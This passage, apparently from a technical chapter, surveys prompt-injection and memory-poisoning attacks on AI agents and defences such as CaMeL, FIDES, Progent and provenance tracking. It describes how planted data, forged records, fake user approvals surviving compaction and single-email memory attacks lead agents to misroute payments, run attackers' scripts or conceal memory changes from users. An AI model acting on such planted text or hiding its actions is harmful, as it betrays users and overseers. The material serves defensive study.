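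Lim and colleagues tested SPILLWAY by replaying attacks that other researchers had optimised against targets other than SPILLWAY. One set, from an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, succeeded 56.8% of the time against the undefended agent and 0.6% of the time against SPILLWAY. This is encouraging, but attacks optimised against SPILLWAY might succeed more often.

The tests support using these filters to reduce the number of successful attacks, particularly those that reuse old methods, but they don't justify giving an agent more power on the assumption that its filter will catch every attack.

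### False data without an instruction

The review that lists the price as €41 contains no instructions, so an instruction filter has nothing to remove. CausalArmor would probably let the resulting email through, because the owner's request is the main reason the agent wrote it. Extracting the price doesn't help either, since €41 has the right format and is within a plausible range.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their method. In their example, a user asks an agent to send a payment to Doctor John, and planted text gives the attacker's email address as the doctor's. The agent uses the expected tool to do what the user asked, and the money goes to the attacker. Both attacks that got past AgentSentry in the adaptive test also presented a false recipient as an ordinary fact. SPILLWAY has a rule against claims that an account number has changed, but that rule covers only one known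 kind of fraud.

Choi and colleagues studied a more deceptive form, which they call agent data injection. The attacker disguises false data as something the system itself recorded, such as the name of a comment's author or the result of an earlier tool call. Against GPT-5.2, these attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time without an added defence. A classifier for planted instructions detected none of the 108 attacks, and 50.0% succeeded. A monitor that checked whether the agent's actions suited the user's task only reduced the rate to 45.4%, because the actions did suit the task. Only the strictest setting of CaMeL, a system that tracks where each value came from and limits its use, stopped all the attacks.

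The researchers also showed that such attacks work on real products, including Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. In one case, an agent accepted a malicious change to a program because a false record indicated that it had already reviewed the code. The product asked the user for approval first, but its explanation relied on the same false record. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have acknowledged the reports.

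Cleaning can stop many of these attacks, but it can also make the model less accurate. When Choi and colleagues stripped quotation marks, brackets and similar characters from untrusted fields, attack success against GPT-5.2 on structured records fell from 41.8% to 3.0%. The share of correct answers without an attack also fell, from 84.8% to 67.9%, because web addresses and file paths need those characters. Adding an unpredictable code to the name of each genuine field blocked attacks equally well and left accuracy at 83.9%. The code helps the model recognise which fields the system filled in, but it can't show whether a statement inside a review is true.

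### Comparing independent sources

A natural reply is that the agent can look for the same fact elsewhere. Suppose it consults three sources, each of which has a 1% chance of containing the attacker's false price. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least two of them are false is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

or about 0.03%, some 33 times lower than with one source. But price-comparison sites often copy from one another. If all three took their figure from the same poisoned page, the probability would still be 1%, and their agreement would make the agent more confident in a false figure.

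Sources also disagree without an attack, most often because one of them is stale. If an attacker has falsified one fact in 10,000, and sources that have not been tampered with disagree on 5% of facts, comparing sources would produce about 500 harmless disagreements for each attack it exposed. An agent that took the majority view could also reject a correct new price because two older pages still listed the previous one.

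Counting sources is therefore less useful than asking who could have written each one. In the courier example, the price table should outweigh the review because only the courier is supposed to edit the table. The agent can apply this rule only if the harness preserves the distinction between the table and the review, but many extractors turn both into plain text.

Some facts have no second source. If a customer changes her delivery address, only she can confirm it, and a message from her account doesn't prove the change is hers if an attacker has taken over the account. The shop can contact her by a route it recorded before the change, such as an old phone number, as careful companies phone a supplier before paying into a new bank account. The agent has to do this even when nothing looks wrong, because a false address can look just like a real one. The agent's owner therefore has to decide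 in advance which changes need a call.

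## Limiting what untrusted content can cause

Since no filter catches every planted instruction or forged address, many security engineers assume that some planted text will reach the model, and design the system so that it can't trigger a harmful action. If the agent that reads the shop's delivery comments has no refund tool, a comment telling it to issue a refund can't cause one, even if the model tries to follow the instruction.

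Limiting what untrusted content can cause is an application of least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the permissions its job requires. A simple version for agents is the tool filter, which uses a model to pick the tools the user's request needs and removes the rest before work begins. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) tested it with GPT-4o on the AgentDojo benchmark, and successful attacks fell from 152 to 20. Those 20 must have used tools the filter left in place.

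Removing tools doesn't help when a job needs both untrusted text and a powerful tool, such as refunding customers whose parcels the carrier reports as lost. For such jobs, the harness can attach an integrity label to each piece of data, either trusted (T) or untrusted (U). Anything derived from several pieces takes the lowest label among them:

T ⊔ T = T, T ⊔ U = U, U ⊔ U = U

where ⊔ combines two labels. The harness then permits a consequential action, such as a refund, only if the decision to take it rests on trusted data alone. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, trace this rule to a 1977 security model by Kenneth Biba. In that model, reading low-integrity data lowers the reader's own level, and a reader at a lower level can't change anything above it.

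The rule is very restrictive in an ordinary agent because a single customer comment makes the whole context untrusted. When Costa and colleagues enforced such a policy on a basic GPT-4o agent, the share of banking tasks it completed fell from 98.8% to 37.5%. More practical systems keep untrusted text away from the model that makes decisions.

### One request through CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, builds on a design with two language models that Willison (2023) proposed in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. A planner receives the user's words and decides which tools to use, but never sees untrusted text. A reader sees the untrusted text but has no tools. Suppose the shop's owner types "send Bob the document he asked for in his last email." The planner writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, which might look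 like this:

```
email = get_last_email(sender="Bob")
name = ask_reader("Which document does Bob ask for?", email)
file = find_file(name)
send_email(to=contacts("Bob"), attachment=file)
```

1. The planner writes the whole program before anything opens the email, so the email can't add a tool call to it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It fetches the email and records that the text came from outside.
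3. The reader receives the email and the question, and returns "autumn price list". The interpreter stores this answer with a record that it came from the email, and doesn't show it to the planner.
4. The interpreter fetches the file with that name and records who may read it, in this case the owner and Bob.
5. Before it sends anything, the interpreter checks the call against a policy. The policy might require that the address come from a trusted source and that the recipient have permission to read the file. Here the address comes from the owner's contacts and Bob may read the price list, so the email goes out. If the check fails, the interpreter refuses or asks the owner.

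Now suppose Bob's email quotes a stranger's message that tells AI assistants to send the stranger the customer list. The reader may obey, but it can only return text, and no line of the program sends anything to the stranger. The planted message could still make the reader return "customer list" as the name of the document. The check on who may read the file would then stop the email, unless Bob has access to that list.

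Two separate models would not be enough if the owner had no address for Bob and told the agent to take it from the email. The planted text could make the reader return the stranger's address, and a correct program would then send the document there. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, credits the DeepMind team with finding this flaw in his design. CaMeL tracks where each value came from, so an address taken from the email counts as untrusted and fails the check. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) expresses this protection mathematically as the condition that changing the untrusted text can't alter any value that passes the check as trusted.

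According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with OpenAI's o3, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and none of the attacks it was designed to stop succeeded. It used about 2.8 times as many input tokens as the undefended agent. The drop of seven percentage points is modest given that protection, but AgentDojo contains few of the tasks that CaMeL handles worst.

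### What CaMeL leaves open

A label records where a value came from, not whether it is true. If Bob has changed his address and gives the new one in his email, it gets the same label as a forged address would. CaMeL can only ask the owner, who has to find out whether the address is genuine. If she has already saved a forged address in her contacts, a policy that accepts addresses from her contacts will allow an email to be sent to it.

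CaMeL also doesn't prevent misleading answers. A planted review can make the agent report the wrong courier price without causing any forbidden action. Information can also leak indirectly. If a program visits an outside website only when a private email mentions a lawsuit, the site's owner can learn about the lawsuit from the visit, even though the agent sent no private text. Narisetty and colleagues note that CaMeL's developers demonstrated two leaks of this general kind against their own system.

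The greatest practical limit is that the planner has to write the program in advance. It can include branches for cases it foresees, but it can't add a step after learning what an email contains. A request like "Do whatever Bob asks in his last email" gives it almost nothing to plan. *DRIFT* (2025) identified six such open-ended tasks in AgentDojo, and CaMeL completed none of them.

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 60 such tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life. In each task, the agent has to change its plan along the way and follow at least one helpful third-party instruction, such as a checkout page's instruction to log in first. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed without an attack, with the attack success rate in brackets. DRIFT starts from a plan, as CaMeL does, but a second component can allow departures from it during the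 run. Progent, described below, applies rules to tool calls.

| System | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 53.3 (37.8) | 51.7 (20.6) | 60.0 (11.9) |
| CaMeL | 0.0 (0.0) | 0.0 (0.0) | 0.0 (0.0) |
| Progent | 6.7 (1.7) | 25.0 (1.6) | 13.3 (0.0) |
| DRIFT | 30.0 (0.8) | 36.7 (1.1) | 33.3 (3.1) |

CaMeL completed none of the benchmark's tasks, so its security there has no practical value. But every task in the benchmark requires replanning, so this result doesn't predict how CaMeL would do on ordinary work. Li and colleagues also told the agents not to ask the user for confirmation, which removed one way for a blocked agent to continue. CaMeL would limit an owner who makes specific requests much less than one who tells her agent to deal with the inbox.

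Open-ended requests also need the most protection. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that attacks succeeded much more often when the user named no action and the agent had to find one in the content.

Several designs from 2026 extend CaMeL without removing this limit. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks the program against rules before it runs, such as a rule that the agent must obtain approval before it disconnects a computer from the network. If some path through the program breaks a rule, the checker returns that path and the planner repairs the program. This avoids hours of work on a plan that would fail at the last step. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a screen, using a plan whose loops and branches cover what the screen might show. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) keeps the labels attached when one agent passes data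 to another, because the second agent could otherwise receive untrusted text as an instruction.

### FIDES

FIDES, a system Costa and colleagues developed at Microsoft, also uses labels but lets the planner choose each step after seeing the result of the last one. When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. If the owner asks the agent to send a colleague a summary of three emails, the planner can pass the variable to a reader model, get the summary back in another variable, and send it to the colleague. The untrusted text affects the content of the message but not the decision to send it or the choice of recipient.

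FIDES also labels data with the people who may read it. If Anna, Bob and Carla may read one document, and Bob, Carla and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carla may read a text that draws on both:

{Anna, Bob, Carla} ∩ {Bob, Carla, Dan} = {Bob, Carla}

The harness can then block an email that would send the combined text to Anna.

When a task depends on the text's content, the planner can open the variable that holds it. This makes the planner's context untrusted, and the policy then blocks most consequential actions. Instead, the reader can answer a question about the text with only yes or no, such as whether an email asks for a meeting. A policy can allow the planner to act on that answer because a yes or no can't carry an instruction. An attacker could still cause a false "yes" and put an unwanted meeting in the calendar, but couldn't make the planner send a payment instead.

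FIDES stopped every attack in the AgentDojo test when its policy checks were on, but 21 attacks succeeded when they were off, because nothing prevented the planner from opening a poisoned variable and continuing. The loss in completed tasks was much larger than one would expect from the figures for CaMeL. Averaged over AgentDojo's four parts, FIDES with GPT-4o completed about 50% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent and 42% for the basic agent with labels and policy checks. The losses were large in banking and Slack, where more than 40% of the tasks depend on what the agent reads. OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, made better use of the variables and raised the completion rate in the travel tasks from 41% to 68%.

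These systems depend on correct labels. Someone has to identify which fields of an email or database record outsiders can write to. Narisetty and colleagues report that the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabeled data as trusted. These systems also normally treat text that a user pastes into her request as her own words, even if a stranger wrote it.

### Progent

An agent that can log in to a payment service can usually do anything its account permits. OpenAI's guide *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions the agent is authorized to take. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with rules that state which tools an agent may call and with what arguments.

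Suppose the owner asks her agent to refund order 1182 and let the customer know. A language model reads the request and writes the initial rules, which allow the agent to look up that order, refund it and send an email. Ordinary software blocks any call the rules don't allow. Once the agent has looked up the order, the model can propose tighter rules, such as one that limits the email to that customer's address.

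The model proposes these updates after reading tool results, so planted text could make it propose looser rules. Progent therefore compares each proposal with the current rules. If A(P) is the set of calls that rules P allow, new rules P′ take effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

so that they allow nothing new. A solver, a program that decides logical questions of this type, does the comparison. Anything that would allow a new call needs approval, which can come from a person or from a setting chosen in advance. In the AgentDojo test, only 6% of updates needed it.

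With GPT-4o, Progent reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% and largely preserved the agent's ability to do its tasks. Shi and colleagues got this result even though they simulated a careless user who approved every request for looser rules. The low rate therefore depended on the rule-writing model not being fooled rather than on the mathematical guarantee. When people reviewed the rules and each expansion, no attack succeeded. With the initial rules and no updates, 2.5% of attacks succeeded.

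Progent is easier to add to an existing agent than CaMeL, because it sits between the agent and its tools and leaves the agent unchanged. However, it checks only an argument's value, not its source. If the rules let the agent email any address, Progent will accept a forged address from a poisoned web page, whereas CaMeL would detect that the address came from the page.

### The June 2026 review and later tests

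Narisetty and colleagues classify CaMeL, FIDES, Progent and several similar systems as integrity protection in Biba's sense, enforced by software that checks every action. They support this approach and work for a company that builds security tools on the same principle, but they criticise the evidence for these systems. They write in their abstract that each system "is validated only on static benchmarks", meaning fixed attacks that existed before the defence did. Filters also looked strong on such benchmarks until Nasr and colleagues attacked them adaptively.

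The abstract overstates the point. Later in the paper, Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge that Progent's developers tested their own system against adaptive attacks and reported attack success rates of about 0.5% to 4.2%. They also cite *AgentDyn*, which tested CaMeL and Progent independently. They make the narrower, more convincing complaint that nobody had put all these systems through the same independent test with attacks adapted to each one.

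They then ran a small test of this type on Progent, using Qwen2.5-7B as both the agent and the model that writes the rules. Their adaptive attack presented the harmful action as a routine, already authorised step to try to get the rule-writing model to allow it. The table gives attack success rates, averaged over three runs.

| Part of AgentDojo | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
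|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office work | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The office tasks don't test Progent, because the attacks failed there even without it. On Slack, the adaptive attack succeeded less often than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that its milder wording made the agent less likely to obey, so the low success rate may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. Progent also disrupted ordinary work more than in its developers' tests. The share of tasks completed under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and each task needed about 15 times as many model calls. A small model probably writes worse rules than GPT-4o does.

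Ma and colleagues provided stronger evidence in the same month. They had a language model rewrite each attack several times, with feedback only on whether the previous versions had worked. Five of the defences they tested had kept the standard attack's success rate near zero on an agent based on GPT-4o-mini. The rewritten attacks got past four of these, including a classifier whose failure rate rose from zero to 28.0%. They did not get past the fifth, Progent.

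*INFUSE* (October 2026) reports less encouraging results. It adapted Progent and the central idea of CaMeL to agents that type commands into a shell, and tested each defence with five models on 200 combinations of attack and task. In nine of the ten comparisons, the defence made no difference distinguishable from chance. One likely reason is that a shell is a single tool that can do almost anything, so it is hard to write a rule that allows useful commands and excludes harmful ones. The researchers limit their conclusion to their own adaptations, which did not rebuild CaMeL's interpreter. But many programming agents work through a shell, so the result matters for one of the most common uses of agents.

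### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers developers a rule that needs no labels or solver. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent working without supervision should have at most two of these three properties in one session:

- **A:** it processes untrusted input.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate with the outside.

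An email assistant normally reads untrusted messages (A), has access to private data (B), and can send email (C), so a spammer can email it instructions to collect private emails and forward them. The developer can remove A by letting it read only messages from trusted senders, B by giving it no private data, or C by letting it send only to trusted recipients or only after a person has checked the draft. If the job needs all three, Meta recommends human approval or another reliable check.

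The rule is easy to apply when designing a product. By this rule, the shop agent is risky because it reads customers' comments, can access their records and can issue refunds. But the rule is coarse. CaMeL can let one agent have all three properties because it controls which data reaches which action. Meta also says the rule does not cover the agent's own mistakes or false information in its answers, and warns that a user may confirm a request without checking it.

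### Approval by habit

All these designs fall back on the user in some way, and commercial agents rely on users even more. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GitHub Copilot in Visual Studio Code, which can read without the user's approval but needs it for other tool calls.

An agent first has to ask for confirmation at the right moment. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that its agent asked before 91.0% of the actions that called for confirmation, though OpenAI thinks flaws in the test understated the rate. For financial transactions the rate was 100%. In sensitive places such as a bank account, the agent also paused if the user became inactive or left the conversation. But the agent asks because OpenAI trained the model to, so planted text that takes control of the model might also stop it from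 asking. In CaMeL and FIDES, ordinary software decides when a call needs approval, so planted text can't prevent the request by influencing the model.

The user then has to read the question, but people who see the same request dozens of times a day tend to approve it without thinking, which Kolluri and colleagues call confirmation fatigue. Willison points out that even experts make mistakes, citing the security researcher Troy Hunt, who fell for a phishing message while jet-lagged. The tests of these systems don't measure how often users approve requests they should reject. Kolluri and colleagues assume that a user would stop every harmful call, while Shi and colleagues simulate a user who approves everything, and real users are somewhere in between.

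One remedy is to ask the user for approval less often. Kolluri and colleagues built PRUDENTIA, an extension of FIDES in which the planner knows the labels and policies and looks for a way to do the task without violating the policies. They compared both systems on AgentDojo with an agent that asks before every consequential action. With o3-mini, that agent completed 24.3% of the tasks without asking, FIDES 50.1% and PRUDENTIA 59.1%. With o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed about half as many approvals as FIDES (19.2 against 36.8 over the whole benchmark) and completed slightly fewer tasks, 73.2% against 75.7%. Measured by how much an agent can do without asking, labels make it more useful, because they identify the actions that are safe to take without approval.

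PRUDENTIA also lets the user approve a source instead of each action. If an email lists ten tasks, she can endorse the email once, and the agent then treats it as trusted and carries out all ten. This approval needs more care than approving a single task, because an eleventh task planted in the email would become trusted too. She has to read the whole email, including any text that her email program doesn't display.

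## Planted content that survives in summaries and memory

CaMeL and FIDES attach labels to data while an agent works on a task. When the task ends, many agents save what they learned as a few sentences of plain text, which may not keep the labels. In memory poisoning, some of that text comes from an attacker, and the agent can act on it weeks later, after the page or email that carried it has left the context.

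### How a stranger's advice becomes a shop rule

The note about the Mill Lane depot could have reached the shop's memory like this:

1. During the carrier's strike in March, an attacker emails the shop a link to a page of advice. The agent opens the page, which recommends leaving valuable parcels at a depot on Mill Lane. The harness still holds this text as a tool result with a web address.
2. At the end of the session, a model condenses the session into memory and writes "Leave valuable parcels at the Mill Lane depot." The sentence doesn't mention the page, and it reads like something the owner decided.
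3. In April, the owner asks the agent to send a camera. The memory system looks for related entries, finds the note and puts it in the new context beside the owner's real preferences.
4. The agent sends the camera to the depot. It then saves a checklist for camera orders: insure, pack twice, take to Mill Lane. Two entries now recommend the depot, and both go back to the attacker's page.

Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, call the second step laundering, because the rewriting gives outside text more authority than its source had. This can happen when the model writes a short summary and leaves out the source, even if it doesn't obey a planted command. Xu and colleagues had six small open models write memories without telling them to track sources. On cases based on AgentDojo, 95.8–100% of the memories presented the attacker's text as the user's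 own history or an established procedure. Larger models with better instructions may well do this less often.

### What the attacker needs

Early attacks such as AgentPoison (2024) assumed the attacker could put entries directly into an agent's memory or knowledge base. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) notes that MINJA (2025) did not need this access because the attacker only sent queries to the agent. MINJA mainly threatens agents whose users share one memory. In the 2026 paper's experiments, the attacker only has to place text where the agent will read it.

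In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) assumed an attacker who controls one document that a user gives to an assistant, but who can't see the assistant's memory or any later conversation. They combined realistic documents with 700 false memories, such as one saying that the user wants exported files uploaded to a certain address. They separately measured whether the assistant saved the false memory, retrieved it in a later session, and acted on it. The table gives the percentages for memories meant to change an agent's actions, when the later task was on a related topic.

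| Model | Saved | Retrieved, once saved | Acted on, once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0 | 98 | 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5 | 96 | 79 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88.5 | 95 | 80 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0 | 95 | 82 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0 | 95 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5 | 94 | 60 |

Claude seldom saved the false memory, but it usually acted on one that was already in its memory. It saved false preferences and beliefs more often, at 64.2%. *Bad Memory in Agents* found a similar pattern in the programming agents Claude Code and Codex. Outside content rarely got them to overwrite their memory files, but instructions already in those files reliably affected later sessions.

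Over the whole chain, between 3.0% and 66.0% of attacks on related tasks succeeded, depending on the model. On unrelated tasks, at most 5% succeeded. Pulipaka and colleagues also tried 25 attacks on the public websites of ChatGPT and Claude, and 24 worked on each. They chose attacks that had already succeeded, so this confirms that real products are vulnerable but doesn't show how often attacks succeed in general.

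### One email in July

*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July 2026 on four attacks on AI agents within about ten days, one of them on memory. That one was probably MemGhost, published the same month in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). In MemGhost, the attacker sends a single email and learns nothing about what happens to it. The attack succeeded only if the email made the agent save a false memory, kept the agent's reply from revealing this, and changed the agent's behaviour in a later session.

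The researchers used a local imitation of the victim's agent to train a model to write such emails, then tested the model on 56 new cases. With GPT-5.4 in OpenClaw, 87.5% of the attacks succeeded when the agent checked the mail on a schedule, and 75.0% when the user had asked it to. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Anthropic's development kit, the figures were 71.4% and 48.2%. Simple handwritten commands to save a memory never worked on either model, so testing with only those commands would have made both agents look safe.

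Asking the OpenClaw agent to describe everything it had checked and done reduced the attack's full success rate from 75.0% to 1.8%. But the agent still saved the false memory in 67.9% of cases. It no longer hid the change, which helps only if the user reads the description and deletes the entry. This countermeasure is unavailable when the agent runs on a schedule, because no user is there to ask.

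Companies have already tried to plant content in assistants' memory for commercial purposes. According to AlgeriaTech's *When AI Agents Remember Malicious Instructions*, Microsoft examined links in email traffic over 60 days and found more than 50 examples of what it calls AI recommendation poisoning, from 31 companies in 14 industries. These counts are of attempts and don't show how many assistants saved the planted content.

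### The memory system matters

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) varied the memory system and used the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna, throughout. They planted text once, in a single tool result, and then let the agent carry on with ordinary AgentDojo tasks, each in a new session. The table gives percentages from 93 such runs.

| Memory system | Runs that stored the text or part of it | Later tasks that retrieved it | Later tasks that served the attacker | Runs with at least one such task |
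|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99 | 90 | 21 | 46 |
| Memora | 98 | 86 | 20 | 39 |
| Letta | 99 | 65 | 15 | 17 |
| Graphiti | 98 | 33 | 8 | 25 |
| Mem0 | 61 | 57 | 8 | 15 |

Mem0 extracts individual facts from a session, which probably loses some planted instructions. Graphiti stored nearly all of them but often returned other facts when the agent searched.

Yang and colleagues then refined the planted text for each system, which raised the share of affected runs to between 30% and 71%. With Graphiti, the refined text worked in 4.3% of runs during the session where the agent first read it, and in 30.1% of runs during a later session. A conventional injection test ends with the first session, so it would have missed most of these successful attacks. When the memory already held about 50 harmless conversations, the planted entry had to compete with more entries, so the attack became weaker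 in all five systems and Letta's agent never acted on the planted entry.

### Does compaction remove planted text or launder it?

In *Compaction Laundering*, Dabirsiaghi (2026) tested whether an attacker's sentence survives when a programming agent's context is summarised. He planted a false statement that the user had already approved a certain command in nine agents. The result depended on how the harness passed the conversation to the summarising model.

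Codex, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code and Continue record the role of each message in a separate field. In 60 trials, none of their summaries attributed the planted approval to the user, though the text often survived as something a document had contained. This result is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 5%. Five other harnesses (pi, opencode, Cline, Aider and OpenHands) convert the conversation to a single block of plain text before summarizing it, and mark each speaker with ordinary words. When planted text imitated those words, the summaries attributed the approval to the user in 87–100% of trials. When the same text didn't imitate a user, pi's summaries attributed it to the user only 6% of the time.

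Repeated compaction made little difference. In each of 54 chains of five successive summaries, the planted text appeared either in every summary or in none. Length did not help either, as pi's summaries presented the planted approval as genuine in all three trials at about 908,000 tokens. By contrast, summaries in the tests by Wang and colleagues lost most of the users' genuine instructions. The two studies used different models and sessions, but a harness with both faults could lose a real prohibition and keep a false permission.

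A laundered approval doesn't always lead to action. In full sessions with pi, the agent first inspected the attacker's script and refused to run it. After compaction, it ran the script in three of six sessions with the planted line and in none of five without it. Whether it ran the script seems to depend on whether the summary preserved its earlier refusal. In another experiment, Dabirsiaghi gave the summariser a transcript with a detailed refusal, which nearly always survived, and the agent ran the command in only 1 of 40 attacked runs. Planted restrictions are more effective, perhaps because obeying them looks cautious. When a laundered line told the agent to leave a file alone, its plan avoided the file 92% of the time, compared with 98% when the user had really said so. An agent that reviews code for security could therefore miss a flaw planted in such a file.

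### Keeping the origin attached

The direct fix for the five harnesses is to keep the roles in separate fields or to alter any outside text that imitates a speaker's label. Dabirsiaghi also tested a check that compares what the summary attributes to the user with the user's actual messages, which the harness still has. It caught 77% of the laundered text and wrongly downgraded 2% of legitimate statements. Requiring an exact match caught nearly all the laundered text but downgraded at least 72% of legitimate statements, because good summaries paraphrase the user.

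For memory, the record of origin has to sit outside the text, where the model can't rewrite it. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) describes one with four fields: which agent created the entry, through which channel, how far the system trusted that agent at the time, and every later change. Xu and colleagues add a rule for entries that draw on several sources:

authority(claim) ≤ min(authority of each source that supports it)

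This is the last section's rule for combining trusted and untrusted labels, extended across sessions. In the camera checklist, the insurance and packing items keep the owner's authority because they came from her, while the depot has only the authority of the web page it came from, however often the agent restates it. The harness can let the agent mention the depot, but it needs the owner's recorded confirmation before a parcel goes there.

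In Xu and colleagues' tests, attacks through memories written by Qwen2.5-14B succeeded in 93.3% of artificial cases without a defence. With the rule, no unauthorised high-risk action went through. They say this holds only if the records of origin and risk are correct, so the result mostly confirms that the software applies the rule. The alternative is to judge an entry by its wording, but *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) found that an attacker can then earn high trust just by sounding confident.

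### Write checks, quarantine and expiry

*The Price of Safety* (2026) sorts defences by whether they act when the agent writes a memory, when it reads one, or just before it acts. Checks at the time of writing are attractive because they can stop an attack before anything is saved. The simplest is to tell the agent not to save memories in response to requests in outside content. In Pulipaka and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 still saved 96.8% of false preferences and beliefs when given a plain instruction like this. An automatically improved version cut GPT-5.4's rate to zero and Kimi K2.6's to 6.2%, but Kimi's rate rose to 64.6% when the attacker adapted to the improved instruction.

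Checking entries one at a time can also miss an attack spread across several of them. *MemIncept* describes one that uses a set of harmless-looking queries, which bias the agent only in combination.

With quarantine, the agent may still save planted text, but the text is kept separate from trusted memory. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* proposes a store for untrusted candidates, from which ordinary software promotes entries to trusted memory only in a restricted, structured form. This makes the memory less expressive, a tradeoff the paper accepts. A milder form is to record each claim as something a source said. The note would then read "a web page recommended the Mill Lane depot", which is true and much less dangerous. *Ground Truth First* (2026) tested a store of this type with 14 questions over 42 trials, and the agent never asserted a planted claim as fact. The sample is small, but the method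 adds almost no overhead.

An expiry date limits how long a bad entry can do harm. If notes from web pages expired after 30 days, the March note would have been gone before an order in late April. Without an expiry date, planted text may keep its influence. In Yang and colleagues' longer runs, that influence faded over the sessions in four memory systems, but with Letta the text still affected about 15% of tasks more than 30 sessions later. Derived entries have to inherit the earliest expiry date among their sources. Otherwise the camera checklist would keep the same false advice for another 30 days. Expiry doesn't stop an attacker who gets an opportunity in the first week, and it also removes true notes that nobody has had a reason to renew.

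### Rolling back one bad page

Suppose the owner discovers in May that the strike page was hostile. By then it has fed three notes and two decisions.

| Item | Built from | Repair | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note 1: leave valuable parcels at Mill Lane | The page | Delete it | Nothing |
| Note 2: the carrier is on strike | The page and the carrier's own site | Reread the carrier's site and correct the note | Nothing |
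| Note 3: insure cameras, pack twice, take to Mill Lane | Note 1 and the owner's instructions | Remove the depot and keep the rest | Nothing |
| Decision 1: send a €900 camera to the depot | Note 1 | Call the carrier and the insurer | The camera is probably gone |
| Decision 2: make Mill Lane the default drop-off point in the shop's settings | Note 3 | Restore the old setting | Any parcels that staff have since taken there |

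The harness would first block the page and suspend all three notes, so that the agent could not use them in new decisions. It would then follow the links from the page to notes 1 and 2, from note 1 to note 3 and the camera, and from note 3 to the settings. A search for the page's address would find only the first two notes. Any session that has already loaded a suspended note must restart, because the text is still in its context. The agent should restore the old setting only if nobody has changed it again, which requires the same version check as any other write.

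Restoring a backup from February would be simpler and would remove all three notes, but it would also erase everything true that the agent has learned since. It wouldn't recover the camera or money sent abroad, or undo the disclosure of a private document. Rollback can correct the agent's later behavior, but actions it can't reverse need to be checked before the agent takes them.

It is difficult to trace a note to the entries it came from. If the agent had twenty entries in its context when it wrote a note, the harness can't detect which ones it used. If the harness records all twenty as sources, one bad page may make much of the memory suspect. If it relies on the agent to name its sources, the agent may leave one out. Deleting only the original entry isn't enough, because copies may remain. In Yang and colleagues' basic test, 18–40% of the tasks that retrieved planted text retrieved copies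 the agent had written later, with or without the original.

*memorywire* (2026) reports a recovery test with 30 poisoned entries. It scored each procedure by

(2EU / (E + U)) × R

where E measures how much of the poison is gone, U how much useful memory remains, and R how well the store resists the poison's return. Removing all the poison for good, along with half of the useful memory, would score 0.67. The best of seven procedures scored 0.64, by deleting everything from untrusted sources. It eliminated four of the five kinds of poison, but evidently not entries like note 3, where good and bad information are entangled. A set of detectors that looked for suspicious content scored 0.036, hardly better than doing nothing. Collateral loss seems to be common, since *Ask, Forget, Repair* (2026) cites a benchmark, MemSecBench, in which repairs often removed harmless memories with the malicious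 ones.

### Rules that also block corrections

Preventing changes to an agent's memory helps keep out planted content, but the memory soon goes stale. *Your Agent, Their Asset* tested file protection in OpenClaw and found that it blocked 97% of malicious additions but also prevented legitimate updates. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that saving and retrieving freely, which helps agents with long tasks, also gives attackers more openings.

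Suppose the shop's memory should receive 50 true corrections in one month, 20 from the owner and 30 from outside, such as new courier prices and customers' new addresses. An attacker also tries to add one false entry. A rule that accepts changes only from the owner blocks the false entry but leaves 30 entries out of date. That may be acceptable for bank details but not for postage prices, which change often and where an error costs a few euros.

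One compromise is for the harness to mark a saved entry as doubtful when outside content contradicts it, but not to replace the entry. If a web page gives a different courier price, for example, the agent rereads the courier's own price table before using the saved price. An attacker could still get true entries marked as doubtful, but the result would be some extra checks rather than a lost camera. For a new address or bank account, the agent would still have to ask the owner, who might approve out of habit.

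## Whether an agent can tell that its information is too old

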